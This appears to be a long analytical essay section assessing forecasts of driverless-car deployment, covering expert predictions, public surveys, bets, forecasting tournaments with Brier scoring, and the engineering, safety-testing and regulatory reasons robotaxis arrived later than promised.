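In November 2017 Philip Hammond, Britain's Chancellor, set a goal of having driverless cars, with no human operator, on British roads by 2021. Parliament did not pass the law for authorising such cars until 2024, and Britain had no commercial driverless service at the end of 2025, so the overrun ratio is at least 2.2. Hammond's date was a target set by a government that wanted to attract the industry, so it is fairer to judge it as a failed policy than as an estimate.

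### Planners and engineers who expected decades

Todd Litman, a transport planner who runs the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada, first published a report on driverless cars in 2013 and has updated it since. He bases his forecasts on how earlier car features spread, whereas most optimists drew on smartphones and digital cameras. A new car feature usually arrives as an expensive option on luxury models and takes years to become cheap and reliable. Because people keep their cars for a long time, the feature's share of cars on the road trails well behind its share of sales.

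When Litman presented the report in January 2015, he expected that a car able to take a child alone to his grandmother's house would not saturate the market, or be affordable for middle-income families, until about 2060 or later. Mobility Lab's *Fully Driverless Cars Will Be Ready in 2060, Report Finds* (2015) records that transport researchers were friendly to him and a younger crowd was more hostile. Its headline is wrong, because Litman's 2060 was a date for adoption, and he thought the cars would exist well before that.

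The latest edition of *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026) compares driverless cars with earlier vehicle technologies. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to reach 90% of new cars in the United States, and are still in only about half of new cars worldwide. Air bags took 25 years and needed a federal mandate. Hybrids had reached about 4% after a quarter of a century. Litman concludes from these cases that a new vehicle technology normally needs three to five decades to reach 90% of the fleet. He expects fully autonomous cars to make up 2–5% of new sales in the 2030s, 20–40% in the 2040s and 80–100% in the 2060s, when they would be roughly half of the cars on the road. Even Litman, the best-known sceptic, has moved his date for saturation back by about ten years since 2015, from around 2060 to the 2070s, which he marks with a question mark.

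Litman calculates that for most travel to be autonomous by 2045, almost every car built after 2035 would have to be autonomous, and owners would have to scrap many working vehicles. By that standard, Strategy&'s five-year timeline for Europe looks impossible.

Litman's case has two weak points. The first is his choice of comparisons. His April 2026 edition still puts electric cars at about 1% of sales, but they passed a fifth of world sales in 2024 (counting plug-in hybrids), and most of that growth came in about five years. A car technology can spread quickly once it is good and governments push it. The second is that he reasons mainly about cars that households buy. A taxi company doesn't have to wait for households to replace their cars, and a taxi covers far more miles than a private car, so driverless travel could grow much faster than the driverless share of the fleet. Litman answers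 that shared cars suit dense districts and will not replace most private driving in the suburbs and countryside, where most Americans live. His disagreement with RethinkX is largely about that point, and the evidence so far is from cities.

Steven Shladover, who spent decades researching automated driving in California, made separate forecasts for different levels of automation. In his 2016 Scientific American article, *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, he wrote that Level 5, meaning cars able to drive in every situation, was a long way off and that Level 3 might be just as remote, but that readers could expect Level 4 within a decade. Level 4 taxis did arrive within the decade, and Level 3 remains rare. Elsewhere that year, he said Level 5 would not arrive until 2075, though it could come sooner, "But not by much." It is far too early to check that date, but his forecasts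 for the 2020s were among the best of the period.

### A systematic review

For *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future* (2023), Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues tried to collect all the published timelines for driverless cars in the United States or the world and check whether any had come true. Searches of four databases returned 2,421 results. They read 633 articles in full and found 100 with a timeline, but most of those had copied it from another source. After tracing the copies to their origins, they had 43 sources with timelines of their own. For company forecasts, they searched the press from 2010 onward.

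A review concluded that no one's timeline for mass deployment had been met by September 2022. The published articles it covered, mostly from research organisations and government agencies, looked a median of 6 years ahead and a mean of 7.6, compared with a median of 4 and a mean of 5 for companies. The review suggests that the forecasts differed because companies had money at stake, while outsiders had no current data on the technology and relied on how earlier inventions had spread.

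Companies probably were more optimistic, but the review supports this finding less strongly than it appears to. Agrawal and colleagues say there were too many company predictions for a systematic search, so they took what they judged to be a representative sample of the major firms. The groups also do not divide neatly into private and public. The published sources include RethinkX and Strategy Analytics, as well as a 2015 paper whose "forecast" came from members of the public answering an online survey. Horizons also depend on when the forecast was made. A company that in 2021 promised a product for 2022 gets a horizon of one year because it had nearly finished the product, or thought it had.

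The verdict "none met" also needs qualifying. Many of the forecast dates, such as 2025 and 2030, had not arrived at the time of the review. The reviewers marked 23 of the 36 company forecasts as unrealised, but at least one of those appears to have come true. Ford's chief executive said in 2015 that some company, not necessarily Ford, would have self-driving cars in predefined areas by 2020, and Waymo opened such a service in Phoenix that year. The verdict holds if the test is "mass deployment", but several of the forecasters had not promised that.

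### What the public expected

Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues asked 18,970 people in 128 countries the question in their paper's title, *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?*, in 15 online surveys between June 2014 and January 2019. The median answer was 2030. In the surveys from 2014 to 2016, between 15% and 22% of people answered 2020. By 2018 only 3% to 5% did, partly because 2020 was by then too close to be plausible. Among those who answered more than once, 39% moved their date later and 35% moved it earlier, a small shift for a period when many companies missed their targets. People who had heard of Google's car or Tesla's Autopilot gave earlier years than people who had not.

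The researchers also asked 38 students and staff at a Dutch technical university, whose median forecast was 2040, compared with 2028 among online respondents from the Netherlands. Technical training may make people more cautious, but these 38 people, with an average age of 27, were not a panel of experts. Most of the surveys also never defined "fully automatically", so some respondents may have had Autopilot in mind.

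Bazilinskyy and colleagues summarise polls of professionals, which gave mixed results. Among 217 attendees at a 2014 conference on automated vehicles, the median forecast for the first fully automated cars on the US market was 2030. That is a much easier test than most cars being fully automated. The same year, a survey of 3,500 transport professionals in London asked when Level 4 cars would be commonplace on British roads. Ten percent said by 2030, and 30% said never.

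### What forecasters say now

The World Economic Forum, which had repeated the 10 million forecast in 2017, opened its 2025 white paper with Boston Consulting Group by admitting that predictions had tended to be too optimistic. They expect about 4% of new cars in 2035 to have Level 4 capability, some of it only on motorways. That is roughly a quarter of the 15% McKinsey forecast for 2030, and it covers less capable cars. They estimate that a technical breakthrough would raise the share to 7.5%, and that hostile regulation after serious accidents would cut it to 0.5%.

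The white paper forecasts large robotaxi fleets in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, up from six cities in 2024. This forecast may prove too low, since Waymo alone already operates in 14 metropolitan areas. However, the white paper doesn't say how many cars make a fleet "large", and Waymo's newer markets have few cars. BCG's *Here at Last the Evolution of the Robotaxi* says growth within a city is slow because operators add only 250 to 300 cars a year and need six to ten years to cover 80% of their target area. That area is about a fifth of a typical spread-out American conurbation, so a service might cover a sixth of the conurbation after a decade.

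McKinsey has surveyed industry experts every two years. The 2023 survey, *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, already found that timelines were stretching. In the latest, *Where to next?*, most dates had slipped by another one to two years. The experts now expect robotaxis at large scale worldwide in 2030 instead of 2029, and driverless trucks in 2032 instead of 2031. The date for private cars that drive themselves in cities moved from 2030 to 2032, a delay as long as the time between the surveys. In 2023, just over half of the experts expected the mass market for private cars to move to Level 3 or higher. Now 39% do, and the largest group expects it to centre on advanced Level 2 in 2035.

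Some of McKinsey's own staff are still more hopeful. In the firm's *Beyond the wheel*, one of them, Mingyu Guan, imagines that in ten or fifteen years every vehicle will be able to drive itself and nobody will need a driving licence, much as Chris Urmson had hoped his son would not need one.

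## Bets, scorecards and forecasting tournaments on driverless cars

Most people who gave dates for driverless cars attached no probability to them and lost nothing directly when the date passed. A few bet money on a forecast or promised in advance to score their own predictions. Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, ran tournaments in which more than a thousand people at a time gave probabilities. These forecasts are easier to score than a chief executive's remark, although several of the results depend on how the forecast was worded.

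### Christiano's bets on ten cities

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made similar bets about a dozen times, because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. In April 2016 he put the chance at 60%, which implied an expected profit of only 20 cents per dollar staked, but his aim was to put his view on record with as many people as possible. He had spent ten to twenty hours on the subject. His main argument was a general one, that seven years is a long time and people are too sure that present limitations will last.

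In July 2023, he counted one qualifying city, Phoenix, and conceded. Cruise was taking riders from a waiting list in San Francisco and Austin, but even a lenient count that included those cities came to about three. He now thinks he should have said 30% to 40% given the evidence available in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

| Stated chance of ten cities by July 2023 | Brier score, since it did not happen | Average score if the true chance was 35% |
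|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The 10% forecast scored far better than the 60% forecast on the outcome. But when an event doesn't happen, the lowest forecast always scores best, and 0% would have scored better still. The last column shows what Christiano's claim implies. If the true chance was 35%, the middle of his revised range, then 60% and 10% were equally bad forecasts, because each was 25 points off. One outcome can't show whether the true chance was 35% or 10%, and the dozen bets don't help because they all depended on the same event.

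Christiano did better on timing than the companies did. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area on 24 February 2026, 118 months after April 2016, compared with the 87 months he had allowed. That is about 1.4 times as long as he forecast, while the median company promise took at least twice as long as forecast. This ratio slightly understates his error, because he gave a 60% chance by July 2023 and so must have expected a 50% chance somewhat earlier. It also counts the four newest areas, which were open only to invited riders.

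The bets are also rare evidence of private opinion. Anyone who accepts an even-odds bet against an event presumably puts its chance below 50%, and Christiano easily found people willing to do so. Three people he talked to who worked on driverless cars said that even 50% seemed crazy, in the same year that Ford and Lyft's co-founder were giving 2021 as their target. Three conversations recalled seven years later are thin evidence, but they fit Levin's 2015 report that most car executives expected to wait a decade or more. Christiano's own estimate fell to 50–60% by mid-2017 and below 50% in 2018.

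### His second forecast

When Christiano conceded the bets in July 2023, he gave a new median forecast of January 2026, two and a half years away, for when a member of the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He had first written two years, but changed it within a minute of posting.

*Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) lists the ten areas that Waymo served in February 2026. Orlando is the only one whose place among the 50 largest US cities depends on how size is measured. It has a little over 300,000 people within its city limits, too few for the top 50, but its metropolitan area is among the 25 largest.

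| Way of counting | What completed the ten | Date | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas, invited riders enough | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando together | February 2026 | 1.0 |
| The 50 largest cities, invited riders enough | Nashville | April 2026 | 1.1 |
| The 50 largest cities, open to anyone with the app | San Antonio and San Diego | October 2026 | 1.3 |

Waymo had been taking riders from a list in Nashville since April and opened the service there to everyone on 25 June (Waymo, 2026). According to the company, Dallas and Houston followed in August, and San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October (Waymo, 2026). The last row counts Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber and may get a human driver. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was running a small service in Las Vegas for people who had applied to ride. Including it would move the Nashville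 date back to February.

On any of these readings the forecast was good, and Christiano made it about three months before Cruise, one of the two leading companies, lost its permits. He also said he would repeat the original even-odds bet with a deadline of July 2028, and he would already have won it. Some of the 2016 bets were harder because they required the service to cover more than half of the commutes within each city. In 2023 his median forecast for that was January 2027, three and a half years away. It will probably not happen by then, because Waymo's service area in Nashville was 50 square miles in September 2026, a small part of a large city.

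### Brooks's predictions about taxis

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, argued that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone demonstrates it. Only one of his 18 predictions about cars, including flying cars, has a "by" date. He predicted that some major city would bar human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. The other 17 could be wrong only if something happened earlier than he predicted. Five of those 17 are about driverless taxi services. The one with the latest date is that driverless taxis will serve every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York, no earlier than 2035, and Waymo does not yet serve either place. The table shows the other four.

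| Service | No earlier than | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, and Cruise charged for rides in San Francisco from June 2022 | Correct, unless the Phoenix suburbs count as a major city |
| The same in ten major cities, over larger areas, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, with no shared use of the cars | Correct |
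| The same in 50 of the 100 largest cities | 2028 | 14 metropolitan areas in September 2026 | Almost certain to be correct |
| Taxis in one major city that pick up and drop off anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024 | Wrong on an ordinary reading |

The 2021 prediction was the closest call. Less than three months before the year Brooks had given, Waymo (2020) opened its driverless rides beyond a select group who had signed non-disclosure agreements. Brooks (2020) had already argued that Chandler, the suburb where Waymo operated, was only the country's 84th largest city and not one that most Americans would call major. He also objected that a remote person watched every ride and that the cars stopped running when it rained. The copy of the table in that review gives the year as 2022, while his 2026 tables give 2021. He says that he has never altered the original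 text, so one of the copies must contain a slip, but the result is the same with either year.

The 2025 prediction is the most impressive of the four. Brooks made it when GM and IHS Markit were both forecasting robotaxi fleets for 2019. He was describing nearly the same event as Christiano, with almost two more years of evidence, and he was right by a little over a year. The part about people driving the cars at other times has not happened, and he now doubts that it will in the first half of this century.

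In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared the 2028 prediction correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 during 2027. He believed Waymo would reach ten in 2026, but it had already done so in February. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it was in 14 metropolitan areas by September. One metropolitan area can contain several of the 100 largest cities, as Chandler's rank shows, so the number of cities would be somewhat higher than 14 but still far short of 50.

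Brooks's 2032 prediction is hard to score. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date, but he raised two objections and did not mark the prediction wrong.

Brooks took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, and his smaller objection is that the car chooses the pick-up point and rarely drops him right outside his house. This is a real difference from a taxi, but the 2018 list distinguished only between pick-ups at marked stops, like those for buses, and pick-ups like those Uber and Lyft already offered. A Waymo passenger can name an address and may have to walk the last few yards, which is much closer to Uber than to a bus.

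The larger objection is that people still help the cars. Brooks counts three groups: agents whom passengers can call, staff who send the car instructions such as ignoring a dead traffic light, and gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs like shutting a door that a passenger left open. He was already using this test in January 2019, before any company had opened a driverless service to the public, when he wrote that driverless had to mean no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Waymo's staff advise the car but do not steer it, so it is debatable whether they break that rule. In his 2026 review, Brooks wrote that the cars get remote help every few miles. In the California data for the third quarter, stopped cars received help about four times per hundred rides, but the data may not cover every request that a moving car makes.

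Brooks has also weakened his own defence. In the mid-2026 post he agreed to count services with remote staff towards the 50-city prediction, which was safe either way, because "the world has changed out from under me". He left the 2032 prediction open, but if he made the same concession there, his only remaining defence would be the complaint about drop-off points. A neutral judge should mark the 2032 prediction wrong. It is the one clear case in which he was too pessimistic about driverless taxis.

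Brooks still did much better than the people he was arguing with. He keeps a slide of 20 forecasts by company executives, copied from a web page in March 2017. By January 2026 the dates of 18 had passed, and by his own strict standard none had been fulfilled. He has also made at least one wager of sorts. When Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat every one in existence at the end of that year, and there were none.

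His newer prediction is riskier. In March 2025 he wrote that Waymo and Zoox would determine whether driverless cars succeed in the United States over the following decade, and that "No one else matters." A large driverless service from Tesla or anyone else would prove him wrong.

### The Wharton tournaments

Between 2016 and 2019 researchers at Wharton ran three forecasting tournaments on new vehicle technology with Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting research. Anyone could enter online and revise their probability estimates as often as they liked. The first, from April to December 2016, drew 1,530 people, but only four of its questions were about driverless cars. One of them, Good Judgment Open's *Before 2017, will Google announce that it will conduct public testing* (2016), closed as "no". Google's car project, by then called Waymo, began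 carrying volunteers less than four months later.

The second tournament ran from July 2017 to August 2018. Nearly 1,600 forecasters made nearly 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, eight of which concerned driverless cars. Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report the results in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*.

| Question | Crowd's early view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's trade-secrets case by July 2018? | 75% yes | Yes, in February |
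| Will a US law allow more cars to be exempt from safety standards by January 2018? | 30% yes | No |
| How many copies will developers make of Baidu's driving software by 30 March 2018? | Split between three ranges | 2,001 to 3,000, the highest of the three |
| Will Waymo launch a public driverless service by July 2018? | 75% yes | Yes, in March |
| Will GM test an autonomous car in New York City by April 2018? | 70% yes | No |
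| How many crash reports involving autonomous cars will California receive in the first half of 2018? | Up to 90% for fewer than ten | 26 |
| Will Audi sell a car with its Level 3 traffic-jam system by 20 July 2018? | Near 0% | No |
| How many companies will hold California permits for driverless testing on 1 July 2018? | 70% for one to three | None |

The organisers judged that the crowd started on the optimistic side in six of the eight questions, and in five of those six it became more pessimistic as the deadline approached. Although these forecasters were not selling cars and were looking less than a year ahead, they still expected more progress than there was. They did correct themselves when evidence arrived. After four crash reports in January 2018 alone, for example, they abandoned the answer "fewer than ten". None of the questions ran long enough to test a forecast like Ford's, so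 the tournament shows more about how people update their forecasts than about how far ahead they can predict.

Some forecasters were consistently better than others. The top ten all had lower Brier scores than the median for the questions they answered. Three of them had also been in the top ten in 2016, though by luck alone even one repeat would have been unlikely. The gap was sometimes large. One of those three scored 0.131 against a median of 0.336 on Good Judgment's scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

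### How a 15% forecast came true

The Waymo question opened on 17 November 2017, ten days after the company announced that it would soon invite "members of the public" to ride in cars with nobody at the wheel. The crowd's probability of "yes" started at about 75%, fell to 40% in early December and recovered to 50% by the end of the year. In January it dropped quickly to 25% and then drifted down to 15%, where it stayed until the question resolved as "yes" on 13 March 2018. Few people gave 15% as their own forecast. According to Kapoor and colleagues, almost everyone was more than 80% sure of one answer or the other, and most of them expected "no".

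The organisers resolved the question that way because of its detailed terms. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017) counted a service for members of Waymo's early rider programme as open to the public, and allowed a safety operator on board as long as that person was not in the driver's seat. Consumer Reports noted that a Waymo employee would sit in the back during the first driverless rides, and that the car had a stop button. By March some early riders were taking such trips, which met both conditions, so the organisers closed the question.

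The resolution was fair under the question's own rules. The conditions appeared alongside the question from the start, and they matched the company's own wording, since Waymo (2017) had said that early riders would be among the first members of the public to take part. Anyone who read both the conditions and the announcement had good reason to keep their forecast at 75%.

In ordinary English, though, the service was not open to the public. Later that month, The Drive (2018) reported that Waymo planned to extend rides to the general public before the end of the year. Even the paid service that Waymo (2018) launched that December was at first limited to hundreds of existing early riders, and driverless rides opened to everyone only in October 2020, more than two years after the question's deadline. The forecasters who said "no" seem to have been answering the headline, since they gave reasons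 such as legal liability and public mistrust, which are obstacles to a general launch but hardly matter to a trial with volunteers. On the 0-to-1 scale, the crowd's 15% scores 0.72 against the official resolution and 0.02 against the headline's plain meaning.

The crowd still favored the wrong answer shortly before the outcome on only one other of the 17 questions, and wording was also the problem there. The question was how many Model 3 cars Tesla would deliver in the year to July 2018. Forecasters relied on a Bloomberg tracker that estimated production, not deliveries, and settled on 36,000 to 43,000. The answer was 28,394.

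The Waymo result also affects the organisers' reading of the year. They took the three "yes" or high answers on driverless cars as evidence of clear forward progress, but only the Waymo question involved a car carrying anyone. The other two concerned the settlement of a lawsuit and the number of times developers had copied Baidu's software. For the third tournament, the Program on Vehicle and Mobility Innovation's *2018-2019 Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge* still lists the full report as forthcoming.

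### A bet on Level 5 by 2030

In a well-known wager that has yet to be settled, John Carmack, a programmer best known for the video game *Doom*, bet Jeff Atwood, who co-founded the programmers' website Stack Overflow, $10,000 that Level 5 cars would be commercially available to passengers in at least one of the ten most populous US cities by 1 January 2030. The money will go to the winner's chosen charity. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines a Level 5 car as one that does all the driving in all conditions, apart from natural disasters and emergencies, with no attention from the passenger.

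The outcome of the bet depends far more on the level of automation than on the location. By October 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers in six of the ten largest cities: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas. If the bet had been about Level 4, Carmack would have won it years early. But Waymo's cars operate only in set service areas, and the IEA said in 2026 that Level 5 was not in sight, so Atwood is the clear favourite. The stakes are little guide to how confident either man was, because even odds show only which side of 50% each was on. Atwood also describes the wager as friendly, and says Carmack suggested it partly as publicity for science and engineering.

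## Why driverless cars took longer than forecast

### From a good demonstration to a reliable service

In 1986 Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself on roads, 34 years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, mentions the truck in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He also recalls that around 2014 (he is unsure of the year) a friend at Google's car project got him a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought at the time that the technology was very close.

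A perfect ride is weak evidence that a car is reliable, because even a car far too unreliable to sell gives perfect rides most of the time. The table counts anything that spoils a trip as a failure, whether the car crashes or just gets stuck. The second column assumes 500,000 rides a week, roughly Waymo's present volume.

| Trips without a failure | Failures per week | A commuter making 500 trips a year meets one | Chance that 20 demonstration rides all go well |
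|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,000 | Five times a year | 82% |
| 99.9% | 500 | Every 2 years | 98% |
| 99.99% | 50 | Every 20 years | 99.8% |
| 99.999% | 5 | Every 200 years | 99.98% |

Someone who takes 20 rides can barely tell the first row from the last, but a company running the service would notice the difference within an hour.

Karpathy calls the work of moving down this table a "march of nines", and he thinks each extra nine takes about the same amount of work. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes 4,500 failures a week, while going from 99.99% to 99.999% removes only 45 for about the same work. Progress therefore looks fast until the demonstration and slow afterwards, even if the engineers keep working at the same pace. He recalls that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, going from 99% to 99.999% would take five to seven and a half years. If Google's car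 was at 99% in 2014, it would have reached 99.999% between 2019 and 2022, and Waymo's public launch in 2020 falls in that range. The fit is partly luck, since the 99% is a guess and the pace is Tesla's.

The assumption that each nine of reliability takes equal effort may be optimistic. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, uses a standard reliability-engineering model in which the failure rate falls in proportion to total test miles raised to the power −β. Perrone, who runs a self-driving company, takes β to be between 0.3 and 0.5. Each tenfold cut in failures then multiplies the total miles required by 10^(1/β), which is 100 if β is 0.5 and more than 2,000 if it is 0.3.

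Both claims can be true if mileage grows exponentially. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. But that growth came after the launch. Until then, Waymo needed a paid employee at the wheel for nearly every mile on the road, which made miles most expensive during the period when it had the greatest need for them.

### Proving that the car is safe

Deaths on the road are so rare per mile that a test fleet can hardly measure them. In April 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles a test would need. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 0.0000000109. If driverless cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, the chance that they would cover n miles without a death would be (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident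 that the cars are better than that, a tester needs a run so long that equally deadly cars would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) = −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no worse than the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google had 55 cars at the time, and they had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009, less than half of one percent of the requirement. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred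 cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no worse than the human rate.

The delay this caused is harder to estimate. No American regulator asked for 275 million miles, and Waymo opened to the public after driving a tiny fraction of that without a driver. In the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objected that Kalra and Paddock treated the car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and test miles add to the confidence they already have. Waymo, for instance, simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the drivers who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other drivers.

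Simulations depend on the developer's assumptions. Without a decisive test of safety, managers had to judge when to remove the employee from the driver's seat, and a mistake could kill someone. This probably slowed the careful companies.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

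An independent study supports the injury figure. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer that caused injury. Waymo's own method adjusts the human figures for unreported crashes and for the streets its cars use, so its human benchmark is about two and a half times as high as theirs. Because the methods differ so much, their nearly equal results are good evidence that the reduction is real, although both rely on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports.

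It is not yet clear whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos, so the 275-million-mile test, which allows no deaths, does not apply. In January 2025 a speeding SUV in San Francisco hit cars stopped at a red light, including an empty Waymo. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, says the crash was not Waymo's fault. It also reports that in September 2025 a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was leaving the road to park, and the rider was thrown in front of another vehicle and died. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's total is exactly two, a count that low would occur by chance about 6% of the time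 even if its fatal crash rate were the same as theirs. Waymo says it has too few miles to analyse deaths separately.

The comparison has other limits:

- It covers five metropolitan areas, none with much snow, and leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.
- Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags, which go off whether or not anyone is inside, show a similar reduction.
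- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is a lower standard than matching a careful one.
- Other American companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate their rates.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) was too sceptical about injuries, at least for Waymo on city streets, but is still right about deaths.

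### Rare situations

A driverless car that meets something new usually stops, where a human driver would usually improvise. Stopping is safe in most places but dangerous in a few. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The truck's two passengers complained of back pain.

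*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) covers 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, including that one. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where Waymo may have made a mistake, it was nearly always being too cautious. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over the teenager's foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

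The right response to a collision depends on what is under the car, so engineers cannot just program the car to move on every time. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, but she ended up underneath it. The robotaxi then pulled over, as a driver normally should after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Companies meet such cases so rarely that they often learn the right response from an accident.

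### Crashes that ended programmes

Teoh and colleagues write that Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018 and Cruise's crash in 2023 were each enough to shut down a programme. The Uber had a safety driver behind the wheel, according to NBC Bay Area, but that did not guarantee that the driver would intervene.

These crashes do more to explain which companies dropped out than why the industry was late. Uber kept its programme going for more than two years after the death, and Waymo began charging for rides in the same metropolitan area nine months after it. Cruise's crash came after every date in the earlier table of company promises had passed, so it cannot have caused any of those delays. But it removed Waymo's main American competitor, which probably slowed the spread of robotaxis after 2023.

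### The pandemic, regulation and cost

The Covid-19 pandemic accounts for perhaps a year of delay at some companies. It interrupted road testing in spring 2020, and Ford moved its launch from 2021 to 2022. But GM had given up on its 2019 launch target before the pandemic began, and Waymo, which suspended its Phoenix service in March 2020, had resumed it by October.

State rules mattered less before launch than many executives had expected. California's 2012 law required a trained driver behind the wheel of any autonomous car on public roads. The state began accepting applications for driverless testing in April 2018, but no company held a permit on 1 July. Arizona was more permissive, and Waymo launched there first. Regulators have had more effect on services already running. California suspended Cruise and, in November 2026, barred Waymo's cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard",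 as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

Cost slowed expansion more than it slowed the first launch. Karpathy thinks Waymo has few cars mainly because they don't yet pay for themselves, though he says he has no inside knowledge. The price of the car is probably not the main obstacle now. Half a million rides a week across 3,800 cars is about 19 rides per car per day, so a $70,000 car that lasted five years would cost about $2 per ride. Other costs include depots, cleaning, remote staff, years of development and miles driven without passengers.

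### Limited service areas and remote assistance

Companies eventually launched by restricting their cars to service areas, which exclude most unusual roads, and adding streets as they gained confidence in them. Kalra and Paddock based their numbers on a car that drives everywhere, and note that a more limited car would need a different human benchmark.

Remote assistance makes up for some of the missing nines. If each case of remote help in California's data occurred on a different ride, about 96% of rides needed none, which is below the first row of the table. Waymo does much better on injuries. At its reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a five-mile trip ends without one about 99.9997% of the time. To open, Waymo therefore needed a car that very rarely hurts anyone and usually stops when it can't handle a situation, with a person available to help remotely, rather than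 five nines of unaided driving.

Waymo says remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely. Karpathy says companies have moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them". Most of the mid-2010s forecasts did not mention remote staff, and a service that depends on them is easier to build than the car those forecasts described.

### What a forecaster could have known in 2015

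The two most important causes were already visible. The Carnegie Mellon truck was 29 years old, which should have made anyone cautious about impressive drives. Kalra and Paddock's RAND calculation needed only a published death rate and a logarithm, and it appeared four months before Ford announced its 2021 car. They also cite a 2014 MIT Technology Review article, *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars*, which described the major limitations behind Google's progress. California's rule about trained drivers was public too, and in January 2014 SAE International had defined Level 4, which limits where a car can operate.

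Forecasters could have expected that some company would have a disastrous crash and allowed some time for it, even though nobody could have predicted which company or when. Nobody could have predicted the pandemic either.

The hardest thing to know was how quickly failures were becoming rarer. Outsiders had isolated figures, such as Brin's 50,000-mile record from 2012, but little data showing a trend. A careful outsider in 2015 could have worked out that a car that could drive anywhere would not be ready by 2020, but could not have known whether a taxi limited to one suburb would take five years or fifteen.

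## The forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020

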